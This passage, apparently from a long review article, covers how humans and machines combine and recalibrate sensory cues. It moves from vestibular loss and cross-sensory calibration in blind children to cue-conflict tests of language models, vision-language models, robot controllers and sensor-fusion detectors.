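| 10° | 0.44 | 3.0° | 1.1° |

In the reliability-based model, hearing shifts by a fraction of the value in the third column, which only falls as vision gets worse. The causal-inference model uses the pull in the last column instead. When vision is very sharp, the flash and the sound are obviously separate, so there is little to correct. When vision is very poor, they could plausibly share a source, but the flash has little influence on the perceived location.

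A causal-inference model fitted five of the six participants best. Hong and colleagues argue that it can reproduce both earlier results, because the effect of reliability depends on the range tested and on each person's biases. The case for causal inference is promising but not settled, because visual reliability had no significant effect across the group, and some of the model's parameters, including the learning rate and the prior belief in a common source, can compensate for one another. The experiments also used different pairs of senses.

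Liu and colleagues give a more general reason to connect recalibration with causal inference. If a voice and a moving mouth belong to different people, the distance between them is real, so adjusting hearing to remove it would introduce an error.

### Feedback can spoil an accurate sense

In the experiments above on conflicting senses, nobody told participants during the conflict which sense was right. *Walking humans and running mice* describes a version of the self-motion experiment in which rewards provided this information. When the less reliable sense was inaccurate, only that sense changed. When the more reliable sense was inaccurate, both changed together, and the less reliable sense ended up less accurate than it started.

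Suppose vision has a weight of 0.8 and is 10 degrees off, while the vestibular sense has a weight of 0.2 and is correct. The combined estimate is 8 degrees off. If feedback shifts both senses back by 8 degrees, vision is still off by 2 and the vestibular sense is now off by 8 in the opposite direction. The combined estimate is exactly right:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0

The person would do well with both senses available but would make a large error in the dark. Testing only the combined judgement would not reveal that error.

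### Living without a sense of balance

People can recalibrate a sense only if it still provides a signal. When disease or a toxic drug destroys the balance organs in both ears, people have to rely on vision and on signals from the joints and the soles of the feet.

*Postural orientation and equilibrium* (Horak, 2006) gives approximate weights for the senses a healthy adult uses to stand on firm ground in good light: 70% for pressure and joint signals, 20% for the vestibular sense and 10% for vision. If the vestibular share disappeared and the other two rose in proportion, they would become 87.5% and 12.5%. Those two sources would usually be enough for standing still on a firm floor. On a soft mat, however, the ankles give poor information about whether the body is upright. A healthy person can then rely more on the vestibular sense, but someone who has lost it can rely only on vision, which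 is unavailable in the dark.

Peterka (2002), in *Sensorimotor integration in human postural control*, compared the balance of healthy people and people with severe vestibular loss by tilting the floor and the visible surroundings by 0.5 to 8 degrees. As the tilts grew, healthy participants relied more on their vestibular sense and swayed less relative to the size of the tilt. People with severe vestibular loss couldn't make this change, so their sway kept growing roughly in proportion to the tilt. Nashner, Black and Wall found in 1982 that patients without vestibular function fell when vision and ankle signals were both misleading or unavailable.

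The speed of the remaining senses also limits compensation. When the head turns, vestibular signals normally make the eyes turn the other way within about 10 milliseconds. Eye movements guided by vision take around 100 milliseconds to begin, so if the head turns at 50 degrees a second, the gaze slips by 5 degrees before they start. A doctor who signed himself J.C. described the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1952, after streptomycin had destroyed his sense of balance. Even his pulse moved his head enough to make letters jump on the page, so he braced his head against the bars of the bed to read.

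Losing balance function in one inner ear creates a bias and also removes information, and people recover from the two differently. The healthy side's resting activity is no longer matched by activity from the other side, so the brain receives a constant false signal that the head is turning. The resulting spinning sensation usually fades within days as the brain restores the balance between the two sides. Walking and standing improve over weeks or months. But the response to a quick head turn towards the damaged side often remains poor for years, because the healthy side can't supply all the missing information about fast movement.

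### When one sense never teaches another

Lacking a sense from birth can also affect the remaining senses. Gori and colleagues found in 2008 that young children rely on touch to judge size and on vision to judge orientation. If the sense that dominates each judgment helps to calibrate the other sense, a child who grows up without clear vision should be poor at judging orientation by touch but not at judging size.

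Gori, Sandini, Martinoli and Burr tested this prediction in *Poor haptic orientation discrimination in nonsighted children may reflect disruption of cross-sensory calibration* (2010). They measured the smallest differences in size and orientation that 17 children and teenagers with visual impairments from birth could detect by touch. Their orientation thresholds were much worse than those of sighted children of the same age. Their size thresholds were at least as good, and often better, which makes a general problem with touch or attention unlikely. One child who had lost vision later was excellent at judging orientation. This fits the idea that early vision had already calibrated the child's sense of touch, but a single case is weak evidence.

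A second study, by Gori and colleagues in 2012, tested the opposite prediction in eight children whose movement disorders had limited their use of their hands from early life. These children judged orientation normally by sight but were far worse than other children at judging size. Less practice with tilted objects, which might explain the results in blind children, wouldn't explain why a hand impairment affects visual judgements of size. In both studies, researchers couldn't assign children to grow up with or without a sense, so other effects of the children's conditions could also have contributed to the results.

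Restoring sight later in life may not undo every effect of its early absence. *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* studied people born with cataracts that surgeons later removed, and found that their ability to combine sight and sound recovered differently from their ability to recalibrate hearing. In children with normal sight, this kind of recalibration emerges only after about age seven, later than the ability to combine the two senses.

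Even people who grew up with all their senses keep some biases. Five of Hong's six participants perceived sounds as farther out to the side than lights in the same place, despite a lifetime of chances to correct the mismatch. Hong and colleagues suggest that an early sensitive period may limit later adjustments, so adults can't fully compensate for new differences between their senses.

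## The same cue tests applied to people and machines

The cue-conflict method needs only an observer's answers, so researchers can use it on machines as well as people. Recent studies have applied it to language models that accept images and to robots that follow written instructions.

### Accurate answers from badly combined cues

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) built BayesBench and tested nine language models on it, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. Newer models have since appeared, so the rankings are out of date. The models had to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. They received the first three tasks as text, an image or both. Some runs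 used blurred images.

Each model also saw its own earlier trials, which showed it what values were typical. An ideal observer relies more on typical values when the current evidence gets worse. To measure this reliance, Ma and colleagues fitted the answers to

estimate = w_prior · m + (1 − w_prior) · x

where x is the true value and m is the typical value. If m is 0.5 and the marker is at 0.8, an average answer of 0.74 means that w_prior is 0.2. If blurring the image moves the average answer to 0.68, w_prior has risen to 0.4.

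BayesBench's consistency score measures how often w_prior moves in the right direction across five changes that should raise it: constant blur, gradually increasing blur, a warning that the data are noisy, a stated range of past values, and a longer history of trials. Each change scores +1 if w_prior rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if w_prior ends above 0.9, because the model then gives almost the same answer every time. With three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

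The score ignores the size of each change, so a tiny rise counts as much as one of the correct size. It also doesn't measure how models weight text against images, because the researchers calculated the two blur results from image-only trials. They assessed cue combination separately, by comparing a model's error with both cues to the error of a reliability-weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers.

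On these measures, accuracy did not always go with a good strategy. In the path task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images, where 1 is the error of always guessing the middle of the range. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight for the image is 0.25%, and a weight of 10% would more than double the error, from 0.010 to 0.022. GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much weight. Yet its consistency scores for the three tasks add up to 11.9, the highest total of the nine models.

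The test itself may explain part of this failure. The text described the path in enough detail for a model to calculate the distance. Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-5 Mini's near-perfect text score to reasoning they couldn't fully switch off. The model may have calculated less carefully when it also had an image.

Many other models did better, reducing the weight of a blurred image when they compared line lengths. Llama-4 Maverick even had a lower error than the reliability-weighted average. Ma and colleagues interpret this to mean that Llama is more efficient than some biological systems, including humans. But they compared Llama with a formula, and a nonlinear method can beat the best weighted average if the errors aren't Gaussian.

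The BayesBench researchers tested a group of people, who answered on phones or computers, but the paper doesn't say how many. The best models were about as accurate as these people or more accurate. The paper gives no cue-combination efficiency or consistency score for the human group, so BayesBench can't show whether people or models combine cues better.

### When the sentence and the picture disagree

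Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, came closer to the human method by varying the reliability of both cues. They showed six vision-language models a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, with a sentence that gave its position either exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.40 and 0.60". The marker had six levels of blur and the sentence six levels of precision, which made 36 combinations with 250 trials each. The cues disagreed by up to 0.10.

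The researchers measured each model's error from the image alone and calculated how much weight an ideal observer with that error would give the image. All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but not enough. Their average image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

The slopes in the table show how much a model's weights changed for a given change in the ideal weight. A slope of 1 means they changed by the same amount, and 0 means they did not respond.

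| Model | Slope if the text error is Gaussian | Slope if all values in the range are equally likely | Same, without the instruction to combine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

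The same answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B look almost ideal in one column and clearly worse in the next. The second column suits the task better, because "between 0.40 and 0.60" doesn't make 0.50 more likely than 0.41. The prompt also matters, since three models responded noticeably more to reliability when the researchers removed the instruction to combine the sources.

A model can produce a good slope without combining the cues. If it copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the image on the rest, its average image weight is 0.3. Human participants who switch between senses create the same ambiguity. Between 39 and 78% of the answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range stated in the text. Copying was the right strategy in the one-sixth of trials where the sentence gave an exact position, but Qwen3-VL-32B still gave a clear image a weight of 0.70 on those trials.

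In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar tested how models weigh an image against general knowledge. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and asked about the colour of "the banana" or "the object". Naming the object made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown in a clear image. They also tried to calculate how much influence the usual colour should have, but the calculation failed a calibration check. Its predictions were off by as much as 0.32 for objects such as cups, which have no usual colour. The experiment therefore shows that naming an object has an effect, but not whether that effect is too large or too small.

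### Robots that ignore their instructions

Xie and Alanwar also tested two robot controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, ten tasks share the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the right one. In LIBERO-Object, another set, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the robot could learn to recognise the task from the scene. The researchers kept the scene fixed and replaced its usual instruction with one for another possible task, gibberish or an empty line.

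| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: follows the replacement instruction | 97% | 97% |
| Object: follows the replacement instruction | 0–1% | 28% |
| Goal: does the intended task with an unreadable instruction | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object: does the usual task with an unreadable instruction | 97–100% | 62–72% |

Removing the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Object but left it almost unable to complete the tasks in LIBERO-Goal. A single controller trained on both sets behaved much the same way, so the difference doesn't come from separate training runs. The result of removing an input can therefore depend as much on the scenes as on the system.

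π0.5 hadn't learned to ignore the instruction in LIBERO-Object, but this caused another problem. When scene and instruction disagreed, it completed neither task in 42% of trials. It gave weight to both cues without reliably choosing between them.

The researchers then tried to make a controller rely on a new visual cue. They trained it on LIBERO-Goal, adding a coloured square identifying the task to the corner of every image. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the controller still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a controller that had never seen the squares. The base model could already use instructions, so there was little error left for the new cue to remove. The earlier two-weight model stopped learning from its slower sensor for the same reason.

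### What training makes a network weigh its cues

Smaller networks make it easier to see which training produces reliability weighting. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) trained ordinary networks on noisy cues, providing the true answer after each example but no labels for how reliable the cues were. When reliability varied during training, the networks learned to combine cues almost optimally.

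In one test with much narrower training, a network was trained on only 50 examples, and its two cues were always equally reliable, either both weak or both strong. It still adjusted its weights correctly when the ratio of the cues' reliabilities varied over a 25-fold range, and its error was only 10.9% above the optimum. The form of the input helped, because the cues came from simulated neurons that fired more when a cue was more reliable. A camera that has turned by 2 degrees gives no such sign of its reliability, because its image is as strong and sharp as before.

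Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, trained a network called MultiNet on moving images and simulated signals from the balance organs. They generated 64,000 pairs of signals, used three-quarters of them for training, and gave the network three targets for each direction of motion:

1. the average of the two velocities, which stood for the observer's own motion
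2. their difference, which stood for motion of the scene
3. a label of "one event" if the velocities differed by less than the median difference, and "two events" otherwise

When the researchers introduced a small conflict between cues, MultiNet's estimate of its own motion moved towards the more reliable cue, as people's and monkeys' judgements do. This happened even though the training target was a plain average, probably because the best guess from a noisy reading lies closer to the middle of the range. Suppose vision indicates a velocity of 2 and the balance organs indicate −2. If vision is noisy, the best guess from it might be only 1, so the average shifts from 0 to −0.5, towards the balance signal.

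Such a network would pass a left-or-right test even though it doesn't weight cues quite as an ideal observer does. If vision became useless, the network would return half of the balance signal, whereas an observer who knows that both cues measure the same motion should use all of it. Halving an estimate doesn't change its direction, so the left-or-right answer would be the same.

MultiNet correctly classified signals as coming from one event or two about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It learned this from labels based on a fixed cutoff, not from signals that really shared a source. The network is more useful for studying how such a decision could work. Some of its units responded most strongly to the same direction in both senses, and others to opposite directions. Monkey brains also have neurons of both kinds. MultiNet tended to combine the signals when the same-direction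 units were more active, and to separate them when the opposite-direction units were more active.

MultiNet also shared a bias with people: its estimate of its own motion was closer to the visual signal on trials that it classified as one event. Random noise that brought the two signals closer together affected both the estimate and the classification. The classification couldn't have caused the bias, because the network has no connection from that output back to the estimate. Rideaux and colleagues still stress that artificial and biological networks differ far more than they resemble each other.

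Training with two cues doesn't always produce weighting. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports on a small network that learned to classify images containing both a symbol and a pattern, either of which gave the answer. It scored 97% with both cues, 96% with the pattern alone and 33% with the symbol alone. A network trained only on symbols scored 100% on them, so the symbols were learnable, but the first network could classify its training images without them.

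Two other designs avoid this problem. *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration* (2021) describes training with one of the two senses silent on some trials, much like modality dropout. Shaikh (2022), in *Learning multisensory cue integration*, used a learning rule that adjusts the weight of each sense according to signals from the other. A simulated robot tracked a moving, sounding target, and its weights for sight and sound came to match their relative reliability. Because these weights reflect accumulated experience, they don't show that the robot could reweight its senses within a single glance, as people can.

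The same architecture can also learn different solutions from different random starting points, so Ghosh and Butler recommend that researchers report how often a network reproduces a behaviour and under what conditions.

### Four abilities compared

The human experiments and sensor-failure tests described earlier allow a rough comparison between people and fusion systems. Most of the machine evidence comes from research detectors, because companies publish little about the systems in their cars.

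| Ability | People | Trained fusion systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting from moment to moment | They shift between sight and touch within a second, without feedback | Some do this, such as UP-Fuse for camera features, but UniBEV's weights stay fixed after training |
| Rejecting a discrepant cue | One cue's pull on another fades as the conflict grows | Often poor without a separate check: false LiDAR points hurt MoME more than losing LiDAR |
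| Recalibrating | They largely correct their pointing through prisms within a session | The main network stays fixed, and an added corrector can help or do harm |
| Working after total loss | People without balance organs can stand on firm ground but may fall when their other senses mislead them | Seven standard detectors scored almost nothing without LiDAR, while three robust ones kept over half their score |

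People seem to do better in every row, but the tests were very different. Human studies mostly use small conflicts between cues and simple judgements, whereas machine studies often remove a whole sensor from a system that is processing a crowded street scene.

The size of the fault could account for much of the apparent difference between people and machines. In the best-known test of sight and touch, the conflict was too small for anyone to notice. Detectors can also tolerate small conflicts. Miscalibrated cameras barely affected TransFusion, so it would have seemed robust if it had faced nothing harsher. People also do badly when they lose a sense that nothing else can replace, as when a driver suddenly can't see and has only hearing to steer by.

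People and detectors also often differ in how much time they have had to adapt. Many studies test people months or years after they lose a sense, while detectors are usually tested immediately after losing a sensor, with no further training. A detector trained to handle sensor loss, such as Grace-BEV, is closer to a patient who has had time to adapt.

The scoring can also make machines look worse. Someone who guesses "left" or "right" is correct half the time, but a detector can score zero if all its boxes are slightly too far from the objects. A constant bias largely cancels out when people compare two objects, but counts fully against a detector's boxes.

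Participants also usually have an easier task. The experimenter gives them one object and tells them what to judge, while a detector has to work out which laser points and pixels belong to the same car before it can combine them. Some of its failures may therefore be errors in matching the data rather than in weighting the sensors.

Other differences are harder to attribute to the tests. Several detectors did far worse without LiDAR than a camera-only detector did on the same scenes, so the difficulty of the task can't explain why they did so badly. A network with fixed weights also can't recalibrate, whatever the size of the conflict. If a camera turns by half a degree and nothing updates the calibration or the network, the error will stay the same however much the vehicle is driven.

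The evidence on how cues are reweighted from moment to moment is much less conclusive. People have a lifetime of experience with darkness, noise and blocked views, while many detectors train mostly on clean data. The small networks show that suitable training can produce reweighting, so when a detector fails to reweight, the cause may be its training data rather than a basic limit of such systems.

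A fairer comparison would give people and machines the same test. Researchers could measure how much weight a detector gives its camera by shifting the camera data slightly. If the LiDAR places a car at 0 centimetres, the camera places it at 40 and the predicted box is centred at 8, the camera has a weight of 0.2. Repeating this with increasingly blurred images would show whether the weight falls as it should. People could also take Xie and Alanwar's test with the ruler and the sentence, to see how often they, too, copy the midpoint.
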